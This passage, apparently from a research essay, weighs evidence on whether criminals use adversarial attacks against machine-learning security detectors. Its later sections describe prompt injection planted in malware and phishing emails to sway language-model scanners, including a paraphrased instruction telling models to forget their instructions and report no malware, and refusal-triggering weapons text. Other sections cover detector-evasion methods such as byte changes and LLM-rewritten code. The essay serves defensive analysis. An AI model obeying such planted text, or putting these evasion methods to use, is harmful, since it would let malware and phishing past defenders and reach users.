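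These results weaken the argument that a system is safe because it has several stages, but they don't show that commercial detectors would do as badly. The phishing sites had gone offline, so the researchers worked from saved pages and assumed that DynaPhish's login test would have succeeded whenever the system reached it. If anything, that assumption favours the detector. However, blurring the logos slightly before comparing them reduced the success rate of one computed attack from 98.5% to 27.1%. An attacker who knew about the blur could account for it when computing the attack, as Roh and colleagues did for the resizing of screenshots.

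A phishing page also has to fool its victim. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* describes two studies in which a total of 470 participants rated screenshots as legitimate or phishing. They recognized 51% of ordinary phishing pages and 63% of those that had evaded a commercial detector in the wild. The researchers also altered pages in four ways to evade their own detector. Participants recognized 85% of the pages with added typos. For pages with a new background, a visible password or extra images at the bottom, the rate was 50% to 56%, about the same as for ordinary phishing.

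The evasive pages from the wild fooled people 37% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary phishing pages. A phisher would accept that lower rate if the filter would otherwise block his page. The participants knew that the study was about phishing, so people browsing normally would probably miss more pages of both kinds. The altered pages show that a page can evade a model without looking more suspicious to people.

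### Products that researchers did beat

In 2019 researchers beat two deployed products. In July the security company Skylight published a way around Cylance's antivirus model. Its researchers had reverse-engineered the product and found that features of a particular computer game counted heavily toward the model classifying a file as safe. They appended strings from the game to malware, and the product let much of it through. This last step resembles what the guesser did to the toy detector, since they copied the strings instead of computing them, but Skylight's researchers knew why it would work. One set of strings worked on many different malicious files, as the forecasters had feared.

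The Proofpoint demonstration at DerbyCon later that year was possible because the company's mail filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed. The researchers collected these scores, trained a copy of the model on them, and studied the copy to learn which words improved an email's score. This optimized attack used a substitute model and required no access to the vendor's computers, but it depended on scores that the vendor didn't have to reveal.

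It is not established whether criminals later used either method. The closest evidence is the news text in TrickBot, which Vitali Kremez linked to the known Cylance bypass, but the text may have come from an ordinary crypter. Use of the Proofpoint method would be even harder to recognize, because a carefully worded email looks like any other email.

The MLSEC competitions put attackers against detectors under fixed rules. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, describes the phishing track from a participating team's point of view. Each team received ten artificial phishing pages and had to get them past seven models that it could query but not inspect. A page passed if the model put the probability of phishing below 0.1. The altered page also had to produce exactly the same screenshot as the original, so blurring a logo was not allowed. The team that fooled the most models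 won, and the number of queries decided ties.

In the 2021 competition, the first-placed team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, or about 32 and 61 per page. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team the first, so the winners may have spent more working time to use fewer queries. Both teams used model-aware manual attacks, which succeeded with only black-box access to hidden models. However, the models were made for the competition, and no provider was watching for someone sending many slightly different versions of one page. The result is therefore stronger evidence that experts don't need gradients than that they could beat a commercial service.

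The strongest evidence for optimized attacks on a real product comes from a more recent paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, published at a 2025 security conference by a team mostly from Google. It describes an attack on Gmail. Gmail first checks attachments against signatures. Running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow, so a model called Magika then helps identify the file type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, Gmail may never run the PDF scanner on it.

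The attacker therefore doesn't have to do the hard part, which is fooling the specialized scanner. Magika reads only 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file. Google had publicly released the model with the same parameters that Gmail used, so the researchers had white-box access to part of a live product. They chose which bytes to change using a gradient method adapted from one meant for language models. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases.

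The 90% success rate is against Magika alone. The researchers mostly measured attacks on this router, and they demonstrated evasion of the whole system only as a proof of concept, with samples they built with Gmail staff. They assumed that an attacker with new malware could get past the signatures. They still consider this a real setting where an attacker would do better to compute an adversarial example than to disguise the malware in the usual way, which takes a lot of work.

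Before Google deployed a defended version of Magika, anyone could have downloaded Magika and run the same computation, though a criminal would have had to find out without Google's help whether the misrouted file reached the inbox. Against the defended version, a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds only 20% of the time.

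## Whether cheaper ways of avoiding detection were enough

The attack on Gmail's file router shows that an optimized attack can work against a product in daily use. Whether criminals would use one depends on what else they could do with the same time and money. They had several alternatives, most of which were older than learned detectors, and some of which involve no malicious file for the detector to score.

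### Methods that ignore the model

Packing hides many of the strings and imports that would give malware away, so a static detector mostly finds signs of packing. In the toy detector, a packer that also hid the suspicious import would lower the malicious file's score from 3.5 to 2.0, and adding a single benign string would then get the file past the detector. The vendor can't block every packed file, because makers of legitimate software also pack their programs to make them smaller or harder to copy.

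EMBER2024 contains 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product missed at first. They make up about 0.2% of the benchmark, but that isn't a miss rate, because the benchmark is not a random sample of the files that reach people's computers. The data also don't show how long the files went undetected, since some vendors may have begun detecting them within hours, long before the second scan. The count also doesn't distinguish carefully hidden malware from malware that was just new.

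An intruder already inside a network can "live off the land", as Trend Micro predicted for 2019, by using remote desktop software or the scripting tools built into Windows. A file detector correctly scores these tools as harmless, because the harm depends on who is using them and why, which the file's features don't show. A vendor can train a model on behavior instead, but the model will raise false alarms because administrators do many of the same things every day.

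An intruder who logs in with an employee's stolen password may be able to enter a network without getting past the mail filter or the malware scanner. A system that monitors logins might flag an unusual country or hour, but it has much less information to work with than a scanner that can examine a whole program.

An intruder with administrator's rights may also be able to turn off the endpoint protection, the security software that runs the detector on each computer. It then no longer matters how hard the model is to fool. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that for AI systems in general, ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. An attacker might, for example, slow the system down or flood it with false positives.

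They add the condition that the attacker already has access. That is a big condition, because he may first have to get past the very filter that an adversarial attack would help him evade. They also cite *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* for the claim, so their claim isn't evidence independent of that paper.

Packing is the only one of these methods that serves the same purpose as an adversarial example, which is to get a malicious file past a scanner. Attackers use the others either to avoid that step or after completing it. A large share of intrusions without malware would not prove that learned detectors had driven attackers away from malware, because a working password would be attractive even if every scanner still relied on signatures.

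### Crypting and private antivirus tests

Criminals who need to get a file past a scanner can pay for help. *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, 2025) defines crypting as using software to make malware difficult for antivirus programs to detect. A counter-antivirus service runs the altered file through many antivirus products and tells the customer which ones caught it. Customers have good reason not to use VirusTotal instead, because files uploaded there can become training data for new detectors.

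On 27 May 2025, American authorities, working with the Dutch and Finnish police, seized four domains that sold counter-antivirus services, along with their server. One was AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police called one of the largest such services in the world (*Key service for malware developers taken offline*). In January 2026, Dutch authorities announced the arrest of a 33-year-old man on suspicion of running it (Red Hot Cyber, *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down*, 2026). He had reportedly left for the United Arab Emirates around the time of the seizure (SC Media, *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands*).

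Criminals had used the seized sites for more than a decade, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. Prices for crypting services ran from $15 to $1,000, depending on how many times the customer wanted to test the malware. The FBI tied one of the four sites, Cryptor.biz, to the Ryuk ransomware gang and to at least 37 other investigations in 29 field offices. These numbers come from court filings meant to justify a seizure. They don't measure what share of all malware went through such a service, but they show that the trade was large and continued long after vendors had added machine-learning models to their products.

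The seizure also supplies some of the evidence missing from the incident databases, because it shows that attackers prepared their files by testing them against the real products. A customer of the service has little need to train a copy of a vendor's model, since the service already shows him whether each vendor's product detects his file. This testing also covers the products' signatures and hand-written rules, which a copy of the model would leave out.

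It is less clear how to classify what these customers did. If software repacked and retested their files until they passed, it was an optimized attack. The US Attorney's Office writes that crypting and testing make malware undetectable "when used together", and customers who paid by the number of tests presumably ran more than one. But neither the prosecutors nor The Record describes software that used the test results to choose the next change, so the activity as described is generic evasion followed by a test of whether it worked.

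### What a new method has to earn

Most people on the Internet have poor security, yet most of them get through the year unharmed. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley tried to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They argued that someone who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on average, so he won't always exploit the weakest point in a defense, although security experts often assume he will. Some people may use their dog's name as their bank password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts are worth.

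Herley's later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, puts this as a condition. The average gain from an attack must exceed its cost:

*average gain > cost*

The average includes the attacks that fail, and the cost includes finding the victims and turning access into money. A criminal who already has a working method faces a stricter test, because a new method only earns him the difference between the two:

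*added success rate × value of the campaign > added cost*

In an invented example, a campaign would bring in $10,000 if every attempt got past the victims' detectors, and 60% of attempts do with ordinary packing. A specialist could raise that to 70% by studying the detectors, but his labor costs $4,000.

| Situation | Success rate | Added revenue | Added cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist does the work | 60% → 70% | $1,000 | $4,000 | Loses $3,000 |
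| Software does the work | 60% → 70% | $1,000 | $200 | Gains $800 |
| Specialist, after packing has mostly stopped working | 10% → 70% | $6,000 | $4,000 | Gains $2,000 |
| Specialist, for a campaign worth $100,000 | 60% → 70% | $10,000 | $4,000 | Gains $6,000 |

The first two rows differ only in the cost of the work, so language models could matter here by lowering it. The third row illustrates Fortinet's 2018 argument that criminals would move to new methods if machine learning made the old ones fail. That argument depends on the criminal having no cheap replacement. If a different $100 crypter brought his success rate back to 60%, the specialist would again add only $1,000 in revenue while costing $3,900 more than the crypter.

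The $1,000 is close to what real criminals might have earned. Herley reports that buyers paid around $100 to $180 for access to a thousand infected computers in developed countries. At those prices, a criminal who attacks 100,000 computers and raises his success rate by ten percentage points infects 10,000 more, and can sell access to them for $1,000 to $1,800.

Sometimes the extra success earns attackers nothing. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who accept the stolen money and send it on in a form the bank can't recover. Each mule can be used only once or twice. Herley concludes that stolen bank passwords are fairly easy to get, and that the supply of mules limits how much thieves can make from them. A gang that already has more passwords than it can use gains nothing from getting more phishing emails past a filter.

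Those prices are old, and Herley's article still treats ransomware as one possible strategy among several. A gang that can demand $1 million from a company may value a ten-point increase in its chance of success at $100,000, far more than the $4,000 for a specialist. So low revenue can't fully explain why ransomware gangs rarely used adversarial attacks. They could have afforded the work, but it would have been worth paying for only if it improved on the evasion they already got from packing, passwords and administration tools. The Ryuk gang, which attacked victims in several countries, still used a commercial crypting service.

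Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, whose total cost grows slowly with the number of victims, from those that need work for each victim. The forecasters were right that fooling a model that a vendor ships to all its customers is scalable, unlike finding out the names of victims' dogs. They paid less attention to a drawback Herley notes. An attack on millions of people is hard to miss, so it draws competitors and makes defenders work harder.

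For a learned detector, working harder often means retraining. Suppose the criminal in the example runs his campaign every week. If the vendor never responded, the specialist's work would bring in $1,000 a week and pay for itself in four weeks. If retraining halves the benefit each week, the work brings in:

*$1,000 + $500 + $250 + … = $2,000*

The criminal never recovers the $4,000. To break even, he would need more than three quarters of the benefit to survive each week. The $200 of automated work pays for itself in the first week. Retraining also makes ordinary packing less effective, but the criminal can repack his file for a few dollars without a specialist.

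### Why attackers put off new work

The invented numbers show when a new method would be profitable, but not whether real attackers think this way. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) tested the related idea that mass attackers don't build a new exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) as long as the old one earns enough.

In their model, an exploit works on a share of N computers, and that share shrinks as people install patches. A new exploit has a large cost C, which the attacker has to pay before it earns anything. The best time to introduce it is:

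*T = (1/δ) × log[C/r − N × g × δ/(λ + δ)]*

Here r is the revenue from one computer, λ is the rate at which people patch, δ measures how much the attacker prefers money now to money later, and g is the share of computers that the new exploit would reach and the old one wouldn't. C/r is the number of computers it takes to pay for the exploit. The attacker waits longer when that number is large and moves sooner when g is large. Using discount rates common in economics, Allodi and colleagues estimate that the shortest wait is roughly 100 to 400 days.

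They compared the model with data Symantec had collected from more than a million computers, each followed for up to three years. For each pair of attacks on similar computers, they checked whether the second attack used the same flaw as the first. In about 20% of pairs 1,000 days apart, it did. Attackers also rarely built a second exploit for a version of a program that they could already attack.

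The one exception involved two flaws in Internet Explorer 7, and it fits the theory quite well. The published code for the second exploit was essentially the code for the first, rearranged and with different variable names. The second exploit therefore took almost no work to make, and attackers adopted it.

Before an adversarial attack can get its first file past a detector, somebody has to obtain the product, work out how it scores files and build a tool. An exploit requires similar upfront work. Allodi and colleagues treat packing, by contrast, as part of the upkeep of an attack, and they assume that this upkeep takes almost no effort because software can repack a file in minutes.

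They also say that widely deployed detection able to identify any variant of the same attack would undermine this assumption. Vendors promised something close to this when they began selling machine-learning detectors. If the promise had come true, repacking would have stopped working, upkeep would have become expensive, and attackers would have needed a new method. Sales of crypting services up to 2025 suggest that this never happened on a large scale. Detectors may well have made repacking less effective, or forced criminals to do it more often, but people kept paying for it.

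The Symantec data are from 2013 or earlier and concern software flaws, so they apply to detectors only by analogy. The model also explains only about 10% of the variation in how many computers each pair of attacks hit.

Allodi and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that only a handful of people have the skill to write exploits. They doubt it because many sellers compete in the underground markets. It is more plausible for attacks on machine learning, since few criminals in 2018 probably knew how to train a substitute model. Attackers who are merely reluctant to change their methods will do so when the old ones fail, but attackers who lack the skill could change as soon as somebody sells them a tool, even while the old methods still work.

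### Attackers with a state's budget

Both economic models exclude the attackers who worry governments most. Herley limits his profit condition to people who attack for money. Allodi and colleagues set aside advanced persistent threats, groups that go after a few valuable targets and have the resources to study each one and tailor the whole attack to it. These groups account for only a small fraction of attacks, so leaving them out hardly affects a claim about attacks in general, but it greatly weakens a claim that nobody uses optimized attacks.

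*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that putting work into individual victims is worthwhile only if attackers can see how much each victim is worth and a few are worth far more than the rest. That is seldom true of home computers. A spy agency that wants the plans of a particular aircraft knows where to look, and it doesn't have to sell what it finds.

If the agency values those plans at $10 million, then by the condition above, raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth $100,000, or 25 times the $4,000 cost of the specialist. Retraining also matters less, because if the agency uses a computed file only once, against one target, the vendor may never get a copy to train on. The argument from cost therefore gives little reason to expect states to avoid adversarial attacks.

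A better reason is that the other methods also work for states. An agency that has an administrator's password may gain nothing from fooling the malware scanner, whatever its budget. Skilled people are scarce even at well-funded agencies, which may prefer to have them look for an unknown software flaw that gets the agency into the network. But if a company protects its passwords well and watches its administration tools closely, getting a file past the scanner may be the best option left, and a state could afford the computation this takes.

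Allodi and colleagues also cite a game theory finding that renewing an attack at regular intervals might be the best strategy for targeted attackers too. If so, states would be less eager to use every new technique than people tend to assume. But the finding is about idealized players, so it isn't evidence of what any agency has done.

### How cheap an evasion can be

In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) directly estimated how much an attacker has to change a phishing page to avoid detection. They trained four common types of model on a public collection of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features rated as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. The models classified between 92.7% and 96.5% of the test sites correctly.

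The researchers then gave every change an effort score based on how long it takes. Moving a surface feature, such as the site's security certificate, up one step scores 1, which represents work a phisher can do within a day. Moving the domain's age or traffic up one step scores 4, because that takes weeks. The attacker may only make features look more legitimate. For each of 300 phishing sites that all four models had caught, a search program found the set of changes with the lowest total score that would get the site classified as legitimate.

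For every model, including the most accurate one, two small changes or one larger one were enough for the median phishing site to evade detection, and a phisher could make them within a day or so. More than 80% of the changes involved three features: the certificate, where the page's links lead, and where its forms send what the visitor types.

Allagan and colleagues also prove a simple limit. If at least half of the detected sites can evade detection with one change of the lowest possible cost, the median cost of evasion can't be higher than that, no matter which model the defender trains. This is why a better model didn't help, and why the defender has to take away those changes instead.

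That turned out to be difficult. The researchers tried using only eight features, mostly ones that are slow to change, but they kept the certificate. Nearly every successful evasion then began with the certificate, and the median cost was still 2. When they also made it impossible to give a site a fully legitimate domain history, 17% to 19% of the phishing sites could no longer evade three of the four models, but every site could still evade the fourth. Using only the eight features had also lowered the accuracy of all four models by about five or six percentage points.

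These results support the view that simple methods were enough, but they also show that a phisher who can query the detector freely can compute an evasion with little effort. The program that found the changes queried the model repeatedly, so by the definition used here it carried out an optimized attack, although it used no gradients. It needed a median of 0.3 seconds per site. A simpler search using only 50 queries did nearly as well, failing on at most eight percentage points more of the sites at a cost of 2. The winning team in the 2021 phishing competition, working from its own knowledge, needed about 32 queries per page. A phisher may still have no reason to compute an evasion when he could guess that a site with a valid certificate looks more trustworthy.

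The study's costs are also not measured in dollars, and its data, published in 2015, don't include the page's appearance, which newer detectors rely on. The program changed lists of features and never built a page. Low-effort changes did less damage in a test closer to what a phisher faces. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested 18 phishing detectors against 12 attacks, including low-effort ones that real phishers would be likely to use. The realistic attacks reduced detection performance by 3% to 10%, and the most realistic ones had no statistically significant effect on some detectors.

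So low-effort changes don't always work, even against research models. A phisher can tolerate these failures because he loses little when a page fails and can put up another the same day. Allagan and colleagues cite measurements in which the median phishing campaign lasted less than 21 hours and 95% were over within 72 hours. An evasion that takes a specialist a week to develop would have to work for many such campaigns to be worth the effort.

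## Whether language models change the answer

Some security tools, called language-model scanners, now give the text or code of a sample to a large language model to get a verdict or a summary. Since 2025, malware authors have been adding sentences to their files that are addressed to these models, an attack that takes almost no time to develop. Some attackers have also begun using language models to rewrite malware so that detectors miss it.

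Both developments came after the forecasts' deadlines. The forecasters may have been right but early, or attackers may be doing something different because the detectors have changed.

### Questions and samples in one stream of text

A trained classifier and a language-model scanner work on different inputs:

*classifier: score = f(features of the sample)*

*language-model scanner: reply = M(analyst's question + text of the sample)*

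Suppose a malware author adds a sentence that says the program is harmless to his file. The toy detector treats the sentence like any other string, lowering the score by 0.1 if it is common in benign software and otherwise ignoring it. But a language model receives the sentence together with the analyst's question. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group Talos, explains that a model that doesn't strictly separate the two can mistake the sentence for an instruction, which is known as prompt injection.

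The attacker doesn't need a gradient, a substitute model or any queries. If he puts the sentence in a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the script, the malware still works exactly as before. Most problem-space attacks are much harder. However, he can't calculate how much the sentence will help, because a language model may follow it in one run and disregard it in the next. By contrast, a benign string always lowers the toy detector's score by the same amount.

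A language model can also fail in more ways than a classifier, which always returns a number. It may call a malicious file harmless, refuse to answer, stop halfway, or reply in a form that the rest of the software can't read. If the vendor built the product to pass any file that has no verdict, a refusal helps the attacker as much as a "benign" verdict would, but if the product sends such files to a human analyst, the attacker gains a delay at most.

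### What malware authors have planted

The oldest known example is FRUITSHELL, a script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. Its author put a two-line comment at the top telling language models that the file needs no analysis and only generates prime numbers, which it has no code to do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists the script as publicly available and "observed in operations". Google describes the comment's purpose but doesn't report whether it ever fooled a scanner.

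FRUITSHELL is a public tool that comes with the comment already in it, so using it is weak evidence that an attacker cares about language models. Copies of the comment in other scripts are better evidence. Fetterman reports that over the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL, so whoever wrote them had probably copied the comment on purpose. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), Talos also traced one evasion text to a named red-team instructor, then found it in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild.

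The security company Check Point published the first report of such text in June 2025, after finding it in a different program. Somebody in the Netherlands had anonymously uploaded the program to VirusTotal. Its author had named it Skynet and seemed not to have finished it, since it collected files but only printed them to the screen. One string told any language model to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator, and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, were given the code and both carried on with the analysis. Hendrik de Bruin of Check Point told The Stack that the program was "definitely not at a nation-state level of sophistication".

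In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident in the AI Incident Database that stemmed from an adversarial example. The database now includes a report on Skynet, though the attempt failed.

Check Point also predicted that attackers would respond to AI analysis as they had to sandboxes, isolated environments for running suspicious files. After security companies introduced sandboxes, attackers came up with hundreds of ways to evade them. McAfee had made much the same argument about machine-learning models in 2017, but this time more attempts followed within a year.

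Xakep, a Russian computer security magazine, reports that in June 2026 attackers added fake instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons to Python software packages, hoping that a scanner's model would refuse to continue. In a different incident, the developer of a JavaScript package repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), he hoped to use up the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

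A more elaborate attempt came to light the same month. SentinelOne's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program that steals passwords and browser data from Macs. The company attributes it with high confidence to North Korea-aligned activity. The program contains 38 fake system messages, with claims such as that a login has expired, the memory or disk is full, or an operation has failed repeatedly. Its author formatted them like the data that an automated analysis tool passes to its model. The messages might cause the model to stop the analysis as if its own session had failed.

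SentinelOne examined the program without running it and did not report testing the messages on a language model. On 23 June, none of VirusTotal's static engines detected the sample, which had been uploaded a month earlier. But nothing indicates that those engines used a language model, and new malware often goes undetected for other reasons. Moonlock's *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis* later reported that 29 vendors detected a Gaslight sample.

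ESET, another security company, gave the name GuardBreaker to a comment in a script used against a target in Ukraine. The comment is a request for help building a nuclear weapon. A scanner's model might refuse the request and never analyze the rest of the script, which downloads more malware. ESET tied the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that has passed targets on to hackers linked to Russian military intelligence, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI* (2026).

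ESET describes GuardBreaker as an attempt and gives no evidence that it stopped a scanner. The company infers from the comment that the group was allowing for an AI system in the target's defenses. That seems right, but the group may not have known whether the target had one. It had also checked for well-known analysis tools in other recent attacks, and adding the comment took even less effort. So the two state-linked groups planted text, although they had the resources to optimize an attack.

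### Hidden text in phishing emails

Much of the text that phishers hide in emails contains no instructions. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, described two examples in a post of 5 May 2026. One phisher copied part of an Adidas newsletter into an email in size-zero font. Another included a passage from a romance novel in almost the same color as the background.

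The newsletter can mislead a model without being taken for an instruction, if its harmless text outweighs the signs of phishing. So although Sublime calls this indirect prompt injection, the technique is closer to the good words that spammers used against early filters, and it might also work on an ordinary classifier. Sublime reports that injections in which the attacker orders the model to do something, the kind that makes headlines, account for less than 1% of what it sees.

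Sublime's product caught both messages. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" different cases in one week, but "we did not see it work." Sublime sells the product, however, and a message that got past it would be less likely to appear in a blog post.

In June, Sublime found a phishing campaign that more closely resembled the attacks described in headlines. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes text placed below a large blank space and disguised as data from the recipient's browser. Part of the text was written in the first person, as if by the scanner's own model, perhaps so that the model would treat it as its own reasoning. Sublime's system flagged these emails too.

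Barracuda, which also sells email security, identified a much larger number, more than a million phishing emails with hidden harmless text, according to OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-generated summary. *A Million Phishing Emails Are Hiding Behind Invisible Text* (2026) dates the emails from April 2026 onward. The million is a count of emails that contained hidden text, not of emails that got through because of it, although both headlines suggest that the emails fooled AI filters.

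These cases show that real attackers plant text for AI scanners, but not that the text has worked in a real attack. The lack of known successes could be partly because vendors mostly write about what they caught. That matters less here than it does for computed changes, because anyone who opens a script and finds a note to language models will know what it is for. If a bypass had led to a serious break-in, investigators would have had a good chance of noticing the text.

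### How often planted text works

Talos looks for planted text with a tool called CAIRN, which searches file metadata for prompts, the addresses of AI providers and similar traces, without downloading or running the files. Fetterman reports 84 distinct samples from January 2025 to July 2026, in four malware families, including FRUITSHELL. Because Talos was searching for this kind of text, the number doesn't show what share of all malware contains it.

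In Talos's tests, the best techniques swayed the outcome in the attacker's favor in only about 35% of runs. But a comment costs nothing to copy, so even a small improvement would meet the condition that a new method has to earn more than it costs.

A vendor could respond, for example, by running the model three times on each file and blocking the file if any run flagged it. If the runs were independent, a technique that works 35% of the time would then succeed about 4% of the time (0.35³). Runs on the same file are probably not independent, so the benefit would be smaller. Blocking a file after a single flag would also cause more false alarms.

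Another drawback for the attacker is that planted text has to be readable. Fetterman points out that defenders can therefore always detect it. A simple search for the FRUITSHELL comment would find all ten scripts that contain it, although attackers could evade the search by rewording the comment.

Cloudflare runs customers' scripts, called Workers, on its own network and uses language models to check them for abuse. Its paper *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026, amid a surge of scripts for routing traffic through proxies, the company's researchers found one containing thousands of lines of notices to AI in several languages. They then tested how much such notices help.

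They took 100 scripts they had confirmed to be malicious or abusive and scattered comments claiming the code was safe throughout each one, varying the number of comments. They then had seven models judge the scripts, some cheap and fast and others among the most capable available, making 18,400 calls, or about 26 for each pairing of a script and a model. An earlier round had used short snippets with the comments in one block at the top, and most of the cheaper models had become more suspicious.

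| Condition | Malicious scripts detected | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 20 comments, most easily fooled model | 67% | 90% without comments |
| 1,000 comments, one of the most capable models | 76% | 67% without comments |
| Comments make up less than 1% of the file, average of models | 53.3% | 67.3% without comments |
| Comments make up more than 25% of the file | 99% | 67.3% without comments |
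| File smaller than 500 KB | Near 100% | |
| File larger than 3 MB | 12% to 18% | |

A few comments could help a script evade detection, but many often made it easier to detect. Another cheap model flagged 91% of the scripts when they contained 1,000 comments. Writing the comments in Russian raised one model's detection rate by 14 percentage points, while some models gave more weight to comments in Estonian.

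Cloudflare emphasizes the share of the file that comments take up, and calls anything below 1% the "bypass zone". File size may explain much of this result. Twenty comments make up a smaller share of a large file, and the models missed most of the large files with or without comments. Comments are also more likely to fill a quarter of a small file, which the models would have caught anyway. The fall from 67.3% to 53.3% compares large files with files of all sizes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the comments. In at least one size group, adding 20 comments raised detection by 4.9 points. One model's drop from 90% to 67% doesn't seem to have this problem, because it compares the same scripts with and without comments.

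File size had a much larger effect than the comments. Cloudflare attributes this to large bundles of legitimate library code, which either exceed what the model can read or make the malicious lines hard to find. Padding a file this way resembles the old trick of appending bytes to a program. It requires no knowledge of language models, and some attackers may include the libraries only because their scripts need them.

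The researchers wrote the comments themselves and inserted them automatically, so a skilled attacker might do better. They also had to shorten 47 of the scripts to fit the models' limits. All 100 scripts were malicious or abusive, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A vendor would also need to know how many harmless scripts each model blocks.

At 1,000 comments, two of the most capable models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. Cloudflare treats this as a separate risk, because a system that blocks a script only after a clear "malicious" verdict might let such scripts through.

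Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model sees the code. This would work against FRUITSHELL and GuardBreaker, but not against Skynet or Gaslight, which carry the text in the program's data. Fetterman advises more generally that the scanner be built to treat text in a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. That is hard to guarantee, since ESET notes that today's language models can't dependably separate the two. ESET's Juraj Janosik told Help Net Security that some other layers of defense may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model.

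### Rewriting malware with a language model

Attackers can also use a language model to rewrite the malicious code itself. In December 2024, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an algorithm that does this to malicious JavaScript. The algorithm has a set of prompts, each for one kind of change that leaves the script's behavior the same, such as renaming variables. It applies them one at a time until a detector no longer flags the script.

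This is an optimized attack that uses black-box search, with a language model proposing the changes. It changed the verdict of Unit 42's own classifier from malicious to benign 88% of the time, according to The Hacker News' *AI to Generate 10,000+ Malware Variants* (2024), and rewritten scripts also evaded other products on VirusTotal. The rewritten code looked more natural than the output of ordinary obfuscation tools, which leave patterns that defenders have learned to recognize. Unit 42 then used the scripts to improve its detection of malicious JavaScript in the wild by 10%, according to OODA Loop's *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*.

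Unit 42 did this work as a demonstration. The language model trained to evade Microsoft Defender, presented in 2025, was also a research project. Neither is evidence that criminals were doing the same.

In June 2025, Google found PROMPTFLUX, a program by an actual malware author that asks Google's Gemini model to rewrite its source code. One version does this every hour. Google Threat Intelligence Group classed the program as experimental because the author had disabled the function that would replace the old code with the new, and the program couldn't compromise a victim's computer. Google thinks the author was probably trying to evade signatures. If so, PROMPTFLUX is a new form of generic evasion, with a language model in place of a crypter. It had no way to use a detector's verdict to check whether the rewritten code was better at evading detection.

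In a more serious case from June 2026, Sophos, which sells endpoint protection, uncovered what Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) calls a malware lab. A threat actor had used AI agents, language models that can carry out a series of steps on their own, to develop ways around endpoint security tools. The lab's core program, which supported nearly 80 modules, generated custom Windows files with encryption and various means of evasion. The actor then used these files for testing.

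This time a vendor had found the attacker's own tools. The attack was optimized if the agents chose each change according to whether the last file was caught, and it would then be the clearest known case. If they only worked through a list of known techniques, they did what AVCheck's customers had done for years, but faster. Getting past an endpoint tool also doesn't necessarily involve fooling its model.

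Other reports of "AI malware" have little to do with attacking detectors. CLOSEDQUORUM, which Talos described in September 2026, chooses its next action by a vote among four language models, so it doesn't need a server run by the attacker. Help Net Security reports that Talos's copy had placeholder keys and that the researchers never saw it run against a live target.

To measure how much AI-related malware reaches real computers, Unit 42 collected more than 400 samples for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) and looked for them in records from customers' computers and networks. According to a summary by the security company Aviatrix, only 12 of 405 samples (3%) had reached production environments, and Palo Alto Networks' products blocked all of them.

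The collection was broad enough to include cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename, so it can't show how many malware authors were using AI to evade detectors. The study supports the view that most AI malware was still experimental in June 2025, when its records end, but that was too early to include Gaslight, GuardBreaker or the lab that Sophos found. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described attackers' gains from AI in the last quarter of 2025 as gains in productivity.

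### Early forecasts or a different attack

The argument that the forecasts were early rests on the reasoning behind them. McAfee expected attackers to study whatever defenders introduced. Within a few years of vendors introducing language models, malware authors, including groups linked to Russia and North Korea, were trying to manipulate them. More organizations also use AI defenses that could be attacked. A survey by the email security company Mimecast, cited by IT Brew, found that 55% of organizations used AI for threat detection and monitoring in 2026, up from 46% a year earlier, though not all of that AI will be language models.

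But the planted text exploits a weakness that the detectors of 2017 did not have. A classifier that adds up features can't treat a comment as an instruction, and FRUITSHELL's comment would be useless against a product without a language model. The attackers also needed none of the steps that McAfee described. They wrote a few lines, or copied somebody else's, and hoped the text would work. These are model-aware manual attacks, like the news stories in TrickBot, but with much clearer intent.

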